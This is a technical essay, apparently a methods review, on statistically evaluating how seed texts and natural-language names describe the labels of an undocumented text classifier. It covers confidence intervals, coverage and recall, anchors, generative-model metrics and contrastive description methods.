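The usual 95% interval for a share is the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 100 out of 100, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true values. With 100 observations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p̂ of n sentences is

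$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

This gives 76% to 90% for the jailbreak label's 84 out of 100, 96% to 100% for 100 out of 100, and 73% to 88% for 82, the lowest score in the table.

Three of the five sentiment labels scored 82%, 83% and 86% without any safety-critical content, so the 84% jailbreak result hardly needs a special explanation. Du and colleagues attribute it to an irregular boundary around safety-critical content, which may be right.

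These intervals also assume that the 100 sentences are independent. Sentences sampled around the same seed resemble each other, and M tends to label them alike. With ten seeds, ten sentences per seed, and a correlation of 0.3 between labels in the same group, the 100 sentences would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones (100 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3). The interval for 84% would then run from about 66% to 93%. Bowyer and colleagues also studied this kind of grouping, in tests that ask several questions about one passage. They found that even the standard correction for it gives unreliable intervals when the sample is small. The investigator can reduce the problem by using more seeds and sampling fewer sentences around each.

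### What high label consistency leaves open

Sampling each seed at its full radius gives a label consistency close to η, whatever M has learned, so the investigator partly determines the result by choosing η. Raising η from 0.7 to 0.9 shrinks the regions and raises the score. The preprint doesn't report the η or the noise level used for the table, so it is hard to tell whether the 91% reflects the classifiers or mostly the settings.

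The seeds were also chosen for stability, since R(s) is higher when the radius is larger. Suppose the sentences around half the texts in a pool keep the label 98% of the time, and those around the other half keep it 70%. A seed set drawn entirely from the stable half scores 98%, although the average for the pool is 84%. If the less stable half contains the refund requests, the score is high because the seed set leaves them out. A narrow region scores well for a similar reason, even if it contains little more than rewordings of one message.

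How often M gives the label to arbitrary sentences also matters. The three highest scores in the table, 99, 100 and 100, appear to belong to legitimate messages, harmless prompts and non-toxic text, which are probably default labels. Without these three, the mean over labels is 89.3%. If M labels 98% of ordinary sentences as harmless prompts, a score of 100% for that label adds almost no information. The jailbreak label's 84% could be more impressive, because a random sentence would rarely get that label.

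### Distances between seeds

Du and colleagues also checked whether the seeds of each label form a group of their own in the embedding space. They used two other encoders for this, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, so the result doesn't depend on the sampler's own embeddings. The *intra-class distance* is the average distance from a seed's embedding z to its label's centroid c_y, here the average of that label's seed embeddings. They first average within each label's seed set Z_y and then over all the labels in Y:

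$$d_{\text{intra}}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\frac{1}{|Z_y|}\sum_{z\in Z_y}\big(1-\cos(z,c_y)\big)$$

The *inter-class distance* is the average distance between the centroids of two labels, over all pairs:

$$d_{\text{inter}}=\frac{2}{|Y|(|Y|-1)}\sum_{y<y'}\big(1-\cos(c_y,c_{y'})\big)$$

They divide the second by the first to get a ratio r, and take r > 1 as a sign of meaningful label structure.

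| Classifier | Encoder | Intra-class | Inter-class | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Sentence-BERT | 0.777 | 0.919 | 1.18 |
| Emotion | SimCSE | 0.477 | 0.596 | 1.25 |
| Sentiment | Sentence-BERT | 0.880 | 0.938 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | SimCSE | 0.533 | 0.595 | 1.12 |
| Spam | Sentence-BERT | 0.521 | 0.998 | 1.92 |
| Spam | SimCSE | 0.346 | 0.615 | 1.78 |
| Jailbreak | Sentence-BERT | 0.613 | 1.025 | 1.67 |
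| Jailbreak | SimCSE | 0.411 | 0.650 | 1.58 |
| Toxicity | Sentence-BERT | 0.763 | 0.947 | 1.24 |
| Toxicity | SimCSE | 0.494 | 0.626 | 1.27 |

Every ratio is above 1, from 1.07 for sentiment to 1.92 for spam, but unrelated sentences can also produce ratios above 1. If each label has 20 sentences and all the embeddings are orthogonal to each other, two sentences with the same label are no more alike than two with different labels. Each sentence contributes one twentieth of its label's centroid, so its cosine with the centroid is 1/√20 = 0.224 and the intra-class distance is 0.776. The centroids are also orthogonal to each other, so the inter-class distance is 1 and the ratio is 1.29. If every pair of sentences instead has a cosine of 0.02, the same calculation gives an intra-class distance of 0.737, an inter-class distance of 0.710 and a ratio of 0.96. Only the first case passes the rule,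 although neither has any label structure.

The rule goes wrong because a sentence is always somewhat similar to an average that includes it, and more so when the average contains few sentences. The number of seeds per label, K, therefore has to enter the comparison. With L for 1 − d_intra and all embeddings scaled to length 1, the average cosine between two seeds of the same label is

$$w=\frac{K L^2-1}{K-1}$$

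and the average cosine between seeds of different labels is b = L²(1 − d_inter). There is label structure if w is larger than b, which requires

$$K>\frac{1-b}{L^2-b}$$

This treats all of a classifier's labels as equally compact, since the preprint gives only averages. The smallest numbers of seeds that meet this condition are:

| Classifier | Seeds per label needed, Sentence-BERT | Seeds per label needed, SimCSE |
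|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 22 | 6 |
| Sentiment | 75 | 8 |
| Spam | 5 | 4 |
| Jailbreak | 7 | 4 |
| Toxicity | 19 | 6 |

The preprint doesn't report K. The Sentence-BERT distances would show structure for only spam and jailbreak with ten seeds per label, but for all five classifiers with 100.

In the sentiment row, K was probably at least 70 seeds per label. With fewer than about 70, an intra-class distance of 0.880 would mean that seeds of the same label had a negative average cosine, which is unusual for ordinary sentences. With K = 100, the average SimCSE cosine would be 0.21 within a label and 0.09 between labels. So the seeds probably have some label structure, although a ratio of 1.12 doesn't establish it.

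Even if the seeds show real structure, it may come from how they were selected. R(s) favours texts near their own label's centroid and far from the others, which would separate the seeds to some extent even if M's labels were random. To measure this effect, the investigator can shuffle the labels in the pool, choose seeds again with the two centroid terms, and recalculate the ratio. If the original ratio is higher than 95% of those from 1,000 shuffles, that would be reasonable evidence of structure beyond what the selection produces. The test needs no new label queries, but Du and colleagues report no such baseline.

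The ratio is also higher for narrow seed sets. Ten rewordings of a single sentence per label might give an intra-class distance of 0.02 and an inter-class distance of 0.8, for a ratio of 40. Counting a small distance within each label as a good result conflicts with objective (2), which is to find seeds that are far apart.

### Spread is not coverage

Suppose an investigator has 100 real messages that M labels 1: 60 about late deliveries and 40 requesting refunds. The seeds reach all 60 delivery messages and none of the refund requests, and every sentence sampled around the seeds gets label 1. Label consistency is then 100%, but coverage is 60%.

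Spread might not reveal the gap. Ten seeds about late deliveries might mention couriers, birthdays, missing tracking numbers and wrong addresses, and have an average pairwise distance of 0.60. Replacing one of them with a refund request at a distance of 0.80 from the other nine raises the spread only to 0.64, while coverage could rise from 60% to 100%.

Measuring coverage requires texts from another source, since any formula for spread uses only the messages the investigator collected. Du and colleagues name coverage as one of their two aims, but their experiments don't include a test on independent texts.

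The most direct test is *recall*, the share of independent texts with a given label that the seeds reach:

1. Before building the pool, set aside texts from the range of inputs, such as real messages to the shop.
2. Submit them to M and record the labels.
3. Using only the pool, choose the largest distance from a seed at which at least 95% of the texts within it have the seed's label.
4. Count how many of the set-aside texts with label 1 lie within that distance of a label 1 seed. Dividing by the number of set-aside texts with label 1 gives recall.
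5. Among all the set-aside texts within that distance, find the share that M labels 1. This is the *precision*.

In the example, recall is 60 out of 100, with a Wilson interval from 50% to 69%. The rarer the label, the more messages the test needs. If M assigns label 1 to 10% of messages, 2,000 messages yield about 200 test texts, and a recall of 60% has an interval from 53% to 67%. If M assigns it to only 1%, they yield about 20 test texts, and the interval runs from 39% to 78%.

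### Precise rules with low coverage

A related method for explaining predictions measures both properties and shows how far apart they can be. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule, called an *anchor*, that is nearly enough on its own to determine the label. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. If D is a distribution of inputs, x is the original input and the rule A(z) equals 1 when it applies to z, then

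$$\text{prec}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\big[f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\big],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\big[A(z)=1\big]$$

where f is the classifier. This coverage is a share of all inputs rather than of the label's texts. To convert it into recall, one multiplies it by the precision and divides by the label's share of inputs. If a rule about late parcels applies to 6% of the shop's messages with a precision of 0.98, and 10% of all messages get label 1, the rule reaches 0.98 × 0.06 / 0.10, or 59%, of the label.

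Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that have a precision of at least 0.95 with high probability. For label forensics, this has an advantage over objective (2), which adds the two aims together. An investigator can reasonably decide that 95% of the sentences should keep the label, but has no comparable basis for choosing λ.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on held-out records from three datasets, about income, re-arrest after prison and loan repayment, with three kinds of classifier for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and average coverage from 1.1% to 28.6%. Coverage was lowest for a neural network that predicted re-arrest, where a typical rule was right 93.4% of the time but applied to only about one person in ninety. All nine results would have looked excellent if the researchers had reported only precision.

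Combining rules greatly increased coverage. A single rule for the re-arrest data covered 4.8% of records on average. For tree-based classifiers, ten rules chosen greedily to maximize coverage covered about half of the records.

Clear limits on where an explanation applies also matter to the people who use it. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a classifier's output and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of cases and got all of them right. Those who had seen one explanation from LIME, which gives each feature a weight, made predictions for 89% of cases and got 68% of those right. The groups were small, but a name like "complaints" without a stated range could easily make people overconfident in the same way.

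*ReasonX* (2026) includes a comparison in which raising the minimum confidence made the anchors less general. Coverage rose for its own method, but that method sometimes returns no rule when the confidence is too low. An investigator can improve an average in a similar way by dropping unstable seeds, and so should report the number dropped alongside the score.

Rules for different labels can also overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues and found conflicting anchors for every dataset and classifier, although Ribeiro and colleagues had thought such conflicts unlikely. For the shop, it would be worth counting how many independent messages are within reach of both a label 0 seed and a label 1 seed.

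*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows theoretically that if the classifier could be almost any function, a rule with precision below 1 may not narrow down the possibilities at all, because the function can behave in complicated ways within the exceptions the rule allows. In practice, classifiers are less arbitrary than that. Still, the 9% of sampled sentences that changed label in the experiments by Du and colleagues deserve a closer look, since they might have something in common.

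### Comparing sampled sentences with real ones

Recall, as defined above, depends on a distance threshold. Measures developed for image generators avoid a single threshold by adapting the distance to how densely the real examples lie. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, draw a ball around each real example, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. They then calculate two numbers:

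- **Density** is the average number of balls that a generated example falls into, divided by k.
- **Nearest-neighbour coverage** (they simply call it coverage) is the share of balls that contain at least one generated example.

For label forensics, the real examples would be independent texts that M labels 1, and the generated ones would be sentences sampled around the seeds. Suppose k = 5, the real examples are again the 60 delivery messages and 40 refund requests, and the investigator samples 100 sentences exactly as varied as the real delivery messages. The five nearest neighbours of each refund request are other refund requests, so none of the sampled sentences falls into the balls around the refund requests. The expected density is 1, the value for a perfect match, but the nearest-neighbour coverage is about 0.60.

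An older measure draws the balls around the generated examples instead. Naeem and colleagues point out that generators tend to produce many unrealistic but diverse examples, so these balls often include far more than the generator covers. For example, a stray recipe among the sampled sentences would be far from its nearest neighbours, so its ball would be huge and could contain dozens of real messages, which the measure would count as covered.

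For two samples from the same distribution, Naeem and colleagues worked out the expected nearest-neighbour coverage exactly. With n real texts and m sampled sentences, it is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{n-i}{n+m-i}$$

With 100 of each and k = 5, the expected value is 0.971, so an investigator shouldn't expect a result of 1 even from a perfect sampler. With k = 1, it is only 0.503. Naeem and colleagues suggest 10,000 of each and k = 5, which gives 0.969. Much smaller samples have nearly the same expected value, though the result varies more from one sample to the next.

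Coverage can be high even when many of the sampled sentences are poor. If half of the 100 sampled sentences are nonsense that lies outside every ball, the other 50 give an expected coverage of 0.875, less than 0.1 below the maximum. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, address this by counting the generated examples in each ball, dividing by k and capping the result at 1. They then rescale the average so that a score of 0.5 corresponds to half good and half bad examples. They also cap each example's contribution to density. In one illustration, two good examples score 1.5 each and a bad one scores 0, so the average is a perfect 1 without the cap but 2/3 with it. They tested these measures mainly on images, so an investigator would have to check how well they work on text.

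Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran earlier measures of this kind through simple artificial tests, and every measure failed many of them. Nearest-neighbour coverage did well on the failure that matters most here, falling as it should when a generator lost nine of ten clusters, whether one at a time or all together. But it failed a test in which the generator also invented new clusters, and its values changed with sample size. Räisä and colleagues conclude that the measures they tested can show only whether one generator is better than another, not whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Salvy and colleagues designed their measures partly in response and report good results on the same tests.

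All the measures failed when the real and generated examples differed completely in one dimension and matched in many others, because the matching dimensions dominated the distance. This limitation is serious for text classifiers because a sentence can fall inside a ball without having the feature M uses, such as lateness. The investigator should therefore submit the sampled sentences to M first and keep only those with the intended label.

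Researchers have begun to adapt these measures to text. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) first compresses the embeddings to the fewest dimensions that preserve at least 90% of their variance, which removes some noise from the distances. Its version of coverage can't rise when someone removes generated texts, whereas the older measure can, because removing a text may enlarge the balls around the remaining ones. The experiments in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) suggest that current embeddings capture differences in quality and variety that people can recognise, though the paper also mentions growing evidence that measures for generated text are fragile. For an undocumented classifier, recall on real messages is easier to interpret than any of these measures, which are best used to compare one seed set with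 another.

### A minimal evaluation

For a classifier with two labels, a basic evaluation could consist of the following checks. The sample sizes are suggestions.

| Check | What to compare it with | Label queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label consistency of 300 sampled sentences per label | The label's share among independent texts | 600 |
| The same number of sentences around random texts from the pool | The chosen seeds | 600 |
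| The same number of sentences around the chosen seeds, without noise | The seeds with noise | 600 |
| Recall and precision on 2,000 independent texts | As many random pool texts as there are seeds | 2,000 |
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | Real texts in place of the sampled sentences | 0 |
| Distance ratio | 1,000 shuffles of the pool's labels | 0 |

The total is 3,800 label queries, less than the 4,000 that the radius search needs for four seeds. The checks that need no new queries reuse texts that M has already labelled. For nearest-neighbour coverage, the investigator can split the independent texts with label 1 in half and treat one half as if the sampler had written it. The resulting coverage is a realistic maximum for texts of this kind.

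The random pool texts are the most important baseline, as in the ablation. If the seeds chosen by the seed score have higher label consistency than the random texts but lower recall, they probably come from a narrow, stable part of the label.

A report should also give K, η, the noise level, the number of sentences per seed and the total number of label queries, including those for building the pool and finding the radii. Du and colleagues don't give query totals, so readers can't tell whether a search with fewer queries would have done as well.

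The independent texts that the seeds miss are often more useful than the recall figure. In the shop example, anyone who read the 40 missed messages would notice at once that they were refund requests and could add a seed for them. Those messages would then no longer be independent, because they had influenced the choice of seeds. The investigator should therefore split the 2,000 texts at the start, use one half to find gaps, and leave the other half unread until the seed set is final.

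## Putting the concept into words

Twenty seeds show what label 1 covers, but a report on the classifier needs a name for that concept. Du and colleagues give a label's seeds to a language model and ask it for several short descriptions of what the seeds have in common. They then check each description with a *natural language inference* model, which estimates whether one text *entails* another, meaning that the second follows from the first. "My parcel is three days late" entails "a delivery is late" but not "the customer wants a refund".

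Let f(s, d) be the model's score for whether seed s entails description d. Equation (9) in the preprint defines the *hit rate* of d as the share of label y's seeds whose score reaches a threshold τ:

$$\mathcal{H}(d)=\frac{1}{|S_y|}\sum_{s\in S_y}\mathbb{1}\big[f(s,d)\ge\tau\big]$$

Du and colleagues set τ to 0.6 and treat descriptions with higher hit rates as more faithful to the label. Because a score of 0.61 counts as a full hit and 0.59 counts as a miss, it makes sense to check whether the same description has the highest hit rate at several thresholds.

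The form of the description also matters, because a sentence can entail a statement but not a noun. The printed names are single words or short phrases, such as "joy, cheerfulness", and the preprint doesn't explain how they become statements. An investigator can put every name into the same sentence template, for example "This message is about a late delivery", so that differences in grammar don't affect the scores.

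### Why the hit rate favours vague names

Suppose the shop's classifier has 20 seeds for each label, and the investigator tests four names for label 1. These counts are invented:

| Name | Label 1 seeds that fit | Label 0 seeds that fit | Hit rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Late delivery | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Refund request | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
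| Late delivery or refund request | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The hit rate is higher for "customer message" than for "late delivery", although "customer message" doesn't describe how the labels differ. In general, if every text that fits one name also fits a broader name, the broader name's hit rate can't be lower, provided the inference model is consistent, and the name "text" would always score 100%.

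Subtracting the share of label 0 seeds that fit a description removes this advantage. "Customer message" drops to zero, while "late delivery" is left with 0.55. Equation (9) omits this comparison because it uses only one label's seeds, even though the investigator already has the other label's seeds and the comparison needs no label queries.

With more than two labels, the investigator has to choose which other labels to compare a label with. Suppose "unhappy customer" fits 18 of 20 seeds for a rating of one, 15 of 20 for a rating of two, and one of 20 for each of the other three ratings. The fraction of seeds it fits is 0.68 higher for a rating of one than for the other four ratings pooled, but only 0.15 higher than for a rating of two alone. The smaller difference is more useful because it shows that the name doesn't separate the two lowest ratings.

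The difference can still be largest for an incomplete name. Without the last row of the table, "late delivery" would win and the answer would omit refund requests. So either the language model must be allowed to propose names with "or" in them, or the investigator must look again at the seeds that the winning name doesn't fit.

### Describing the difference between two collections

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had already worked on contrastive naming for collections of text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They used a *proposer* to suggest descriptions and a *verifier* to test them on more texts. For label forensics, the two collections would be the texts with label 1 and the texts with label 0.

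The proposer was GPT-3, which could take only a few texts at a time. Zhong and colleagues gave it five from each collection and asked it to complete a sentence about how group 1 compares with group 0. Because the collections could overlap, the researchers first trained another model to tell them apart and used it to pick clear examples for some of the prompts. They obtained 60 descriptions this way.

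The verifier then compared random pairs, with one text from each collection. For a description like "is more positive", it judged whether the first text was more positive than the second, then repeated the question with the texts swapped. With V = 1 for "yes" and V = 0 for "no", the score for one pair is

$$\hat h_d(x_1,x_0)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(d,x_1,x_0)-V(d,x_0,x_1)+1\big)$$

Names are ranked by their average over 400 pairs. If each text either fits a name or doesn't, and fractions p₁ and p₀ of the two collections fit it, the expected average is (1 + p₁ − p₀)/2. This would be 0.5 for "customer message", the same as guessing, and 0.775 for "late delivery". Since the expected average increases with p₁ − p₀, it ranks the names in the same order as the difference in the table.

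Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 classification tasks whose positive class already had a human description. They counted a task as solved if one of the system's top five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as the human one. With a smaller GPT-3 model as the proposer, the system solved 7% of the tasks without a verifier and, by their counts, 31% with a verifier that checked candidate descriptions on more texts. Training the proposer on examples raised this to 61%, and a larger proposer reached 76%.

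Some of the disagreements came from errors in the human descriptions. One well-known dataset supposedly separates subjective from objective sentences, but the system described its two classes as film review quotes and film plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its creators had collected the sentences from those two sources. Several later papers had used the dataset as a general test of subjectivity. An investigator could easily encounter a classifier trained on such data. Its declared concept would be "subjective", but it may have learned to tell reviews from plot summaries.

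### Keeping the test honest

A language model can propose so many names that one of them will fit by luck. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, guard against this by splitting each collection in half. The system sees only one half, and people judge its descriptions on the other. If T(d, x) is how certain the judges are that description d is true of text x, the *validity* of d is

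$$V(d)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\big[T(d,x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[T(d,x)\big]$$

where A and B are the unseen halves. This is again the difference between the two shares. Du and colleagues propose names from the seeds and score them on the same seeds, so a name that happens to suit those seeds gets an inflated score. The pool texts that didn't become seeds could serve as the unseen half, although their near-duplicates should go into the same half. The independent texts from the recall test would be better still.

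Using a language model to judge descriptions also inflates the results. For five descriptions that Zhong and colleagues printed with both kinds of score, the model's estimates of validity averaged 0.25, while the human judges' averaged 0.11. Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because they picked descriptions that the model had scored highly on the half of the data it was given. Across all 13 descriptions they kept, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71, so the model's ranking was informative even though its scores were too high.

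The system was tested on 300 pairs of artificial text collections, each with a known difference to find. With GPT-4 as the proposer, it was right 27% of the time when it tested its candidates and 8% of the time when it picked one at random. These figures are low partly because each pair also differed in a more obvious way, such as English against French, which the system had to ignore by following a stated goal. Without the goal, accuracy fell from 27% to 15%. Someone investigating an unknown classifier has no such goal to give, but in that case "is in English" might well be the right answer.

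Later work on comparing the outputs of two language models has refined the scoring. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a language model checks whether each document has a proposed property, and a difference counts as valid if the share of documents with the property differs between the two models by more than one percentage point. That threshold is far too low for 20 seeds per label, because one seed changes a share by five points.

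*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) measures separately how often a description applies and how often it indicates the correct side when it does. To adapt this to labels, the investigator can draw one seed from each label and check whether the name fits exactly one of them. "Late delivery" fits exactly one seed in 59% of pairs, and in 97% of those it fits the seed from label 1. A name like "late birthday present" might be 100% accurate but apply to only 5% of pairs. With both numbers, the investigator can tell a name that is too narrow from one that is wrong.

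*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests descriptions on unseen texts and corrects for the number tested. It uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Zhong and colleagues used the same correction in 2023 and kept 13 of 21 descriptions at a limit of 10%. In the shop example, a split as uneven as 12 and 1 would arise by chance less than once in 4,000 times. "Late delivery" would therefore still pass if it were one of 60 candidates, as long as the test used fresh, independent texts.

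The 2026 paper uses a prompt that emphasises differences in content over differences in style or formatting. An investigator should leave that instruction out, because M may have learned to recognise long messages or capital letters.

Comparing collections doesn't show why M assigns its labels. In the 2023 paper, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did, but Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention people in general more often. Similarly, if the two labels' pools came mostly from different sources, the name that best distinguishes them might describe the sources rather than M.

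### Writing new texts from the name

The investigator can test a name by writing new texts that fit the name and submitting them to M. Zhong and colleagues (2022) found that the spam messages in one dataset contained more hyperlinks than the other messages. They took a classifier that was trained on that dataset and was 99% accurate on similar messages, and gave it ten of their own work messages that contained web addresses. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but none after they removed the addresses.

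Ten messages is a small sample, but only the addresses changed, so each message served as its own comparison, which strengthens the test. The test also needed only hard labels. A name based on the seeds alone, such as "advertising", might not have reflected the effect of the addresses.

The entailment hit rate estimates how often a text with label 1 fits the name, while the newly generated texts show how often a text that fits the name gets label 1. A name can do well on one test and badly on the other, particularly when the label is rare. Suppose the seeds are typical of 1,000 messages to the shop, of which M labels 100 as 1. "Late delivery" fits 60 of those 100, but it also fits 45 of the other 900, such as "What happens if a delivery is late?" M would then return 1 for only 60 of the 105 messages that fit the name, or 57%. Sending M a mixture of complaints and questions about late deliveries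 would reveal the problem, and the investigator could change the name to "complaint about a late delivery".

The test can mislead if the new texts are too alike. A language model asked for complaints to a shop might write mostly about late parcels and refunds, so "complaint" would pass although it is too broad. The investigator should also ask for unusual examples, such as complaints about a crashing website or a lamp in the wrong colour. If every text repeats the words of the name, a classifier that only detects the word "late" would appear to recognise late deliveries. When Zhong and colleagues generated training examples for their system, they banned such words for each description. For M, it would be useful to write some texts with the word and some without, and compare the labels.

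### A test with planted concepts

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, made this kind of test part of a naming method called *Summarize and Score* (SASC). It explains any function f that turns a text into a number, such as a single neuron in a language model or a model of how a small region of the brain responds to language. The method has five steps:

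1. Take all the three-word sequences from a body of text and calculate f for each.
2. Pick 30 at random from the 50 with the highest values.
3. Have a language model summarise them, and collect five candidate explanations.
4. For each candidate, have the language model write ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't.
5. Return the candidate whose fitting sentences raise f the most.

The score in the last step is the average value of f for the fitting sentences minus the average for the others, divided by σ_f, the standard deviation of f over the body of text:

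$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^+)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^-)\big]}{\sigma_f}$$

Like the contrastive scores, this test gives no credit to a name that fits everything. It also measures f, so a name doesn't pass just because a language model rates it as plausible.

Singh and colleagues tested how often the method gives the right answer by building 54 functions around known phrases, such as "related to math". Each function returned high values for texts whose embeddings were close to the phrase's embedding. The researchers then checked by hand whether the method's explanation of each function matched its phrase.

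| Setting | SASC | Without the scoring steps |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences from a relevant dataset | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Word sequences from a random dataset | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Random noise added to f | 67.9% | 45.6% |

Writing and testing new sentences raised accuracy in all three settings. The gain was 22 points when f was noisy, but Singh and colleagues added the noise only while choosing word sequences, so the scoring steps used clean values. A classifier with unreliable outputs would add noise to both stages.

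For an undocumented classifier, the 67% result with a random dataset is more important than the headline 88%, because it is closer to the investigator's situation. The investigator doesn't know in advance which texts are relevant, and a language model can hardly summarise examples as "related to math" if the dataset contains no mathematics.

Both figures may also be optimistic because Singh and colleagues defined each function by its distance from a short phrase, which guaranteed that a short phrase could describe it. They acknowledge that the method assumes such a description exists and that it doesn't suit functions that respond to an incoherent set of inputs. The shop's label 1 has two separate parts, so it may already be difficult for the method. Some of the method's wrong answers were also as vague as "customer message". For "ungrammatical", it returned "language".

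For features inside the language model BERT, the SASC explanation scored higher than one written by a person 61% of the time. This comparison is harder to interpret because SASC picks the best of five candidates by that same score, and the people had no chance to do so.

### What changes with hard labels

M returns a class rather than a quantity, so for label 1 we can set f to 1 when M returns 1 and to 0 otherwise. The ranking in step 2 then fails because every text with label 1 has the same value. The investigator could instead rank texts by sampling radius, which would take many more label queries, or draw from the whole pool. Whole sentences would also be better than three-word sequences, since we can learn little about a message from "was due on", whatever label that sequence gets.

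The score becomes the share of fitting texts that get label 1 minus the share of other texts that do. If 18 of 20 fitting texts and two of 20 others get label 1, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dividing by σ_f no longer helps, so the investigator should report the plain difference. For a label that covers a share p of texts, σ_f is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing would turn the same difference of 0.8 into 1.6 for a label that covers half of all texts and 8.0 for a label that covers one in 100.

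Hard labels also carry less information per text, so the test needs more texts. Suppose M returns 1 for 90% of the texts written from the right name and 70% of those written from a slightly worse one. With ten texts for each name, the worse name scores higher about 13% of the time if ties are settled at random. With 50 texts each, this happens less than 1% of the time. Testing five candidates with 50 fitting texts each, plus one shared set of 50 neutral texts, would take 300 label queries, less than a third of the number needed for one radius search. Singh and colleagues suggest real neutral texts as an alternative to generated ones, because a language model may not write unrelated texts properly.

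The language model can be an open one. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with LLaMA-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy was 87% with LLaMA-2 as the summariser and 85% with it as the writer.

### Searching through descriptions of images

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach in *Domain Bridge*, which needs only hard labels. They start with a description and look for a better one, using the objective introduced earlier, which rewards pictures that get the intended label and penalises narrow descriptions. The search builds a tree of descriptions:

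1. Start with a broad description, such as "place".
2. Generate m pictures from it and submit them to the classifier. If k of them get the intended label, the description's relevance is k/m.
3. If an early description gets no hits, have a language model add details, such as a colour or a pose, and try again.
4. Drop any description that is no more relevant than the one it came from.
5. Turn the pictures that got the intended label back into descriptions, shorten the long ones and merge similar ones.
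6. Repeat from step 2 with the new descriptions until relevance stops rising or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

Zhang and colleagues apply the full objective only after the search, when they pick the best description. The search uses only relevance, so the penalty for narrow descriptions can't bring back a broader one that the search has already dropped.

This search identified 360 of the 365 scene classes, although the scene classifier puts only 55% of test photographs into the right class. A class's concept can evidently be recognisable even if the classifier often mislabels individual pictures, perhaps because generated pictures tend to be typical. The search reached the same final answers from both starting points, but it took at most two rounds from "place" and up to eight from 1,000 unrelated class names.

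Zhang and colleagues also tried classifiers from Hugging Face and identified 97 of 100 foods, missing only French onion soup, hot and sour soup, and miso soup. The program that turned pictures into words listed ingredients instead of naming the soups. For a classifier that detects pneumonia, the search found that both classes contained black-and-white chest X-rays showing ribs, but it couldn't tell the classes apart.

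The X-ray result has the same problem as "customer message", because the name fits both labels. This should have been clear from the relevance scores. With two labels, the shares of pictures that get each label must add up to 1, so the same description can't have a relevance above one half for both. Zhang and colleagues don't report these shares, but an investigator who did would know at once that the description covers the classifier's subject rather than the difference between its labels.

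Results for a classifier of 40 facial attributes show a similar pattern. The search returned "woman" for "oval face", "rosy cheeks" and "wearing necklace", and "person" for "chubby", "double chin" and "narrow eyes". Comparing names across attributes would have shown that these were too vague. For "big nose" it returned "man, sims 4", probably because characters in that video game often have exaggerated features.

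For the label "no beard", the search returned "man, tie and shirt". Pictures generated from that description consistently got the "no beard" label, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier seems to rely partly on clothing. This may be true, but the image generator may also tend to draw men in ties without beards, in which case the classifier could be relying only on their chins. To find out, the investigator could generate men with and without beards, each with and without a tie. If bearded men in ties get "no beard", clothing matters. With 50 pictures in each of the four groups, this test takes 200 label queries.

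*Domain Bridge* also includes a harder test of names. Zhang and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures from their descriptions of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a new classifier on them without using the original classifier's labels. The new classifier got 95.2% of the real test photographs right, slightly more than the original's 94.9%. For text, one could write messages from all the label names, train a classifier on them and see how often it agrees with M on real messages. If the names left out refund requests, the new classifier would get every refund request in the test wrong.

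### Methods that need more access

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also searches through descriptions of images, but it needs the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. It doesn't need the classifier's internal parameters or any training images. At each step, an image generator draws a picture from the current description, and the method compares the class's probability with a running average of earlier values. It then selects a written instruction based on whether the probability has risen, fallen or stayed flat, and on how far it is from a target. One language model turns the instruction into a critique, and another rewrites the description. The method also keeps a list of the five words that produce the highest probabilities on their own.

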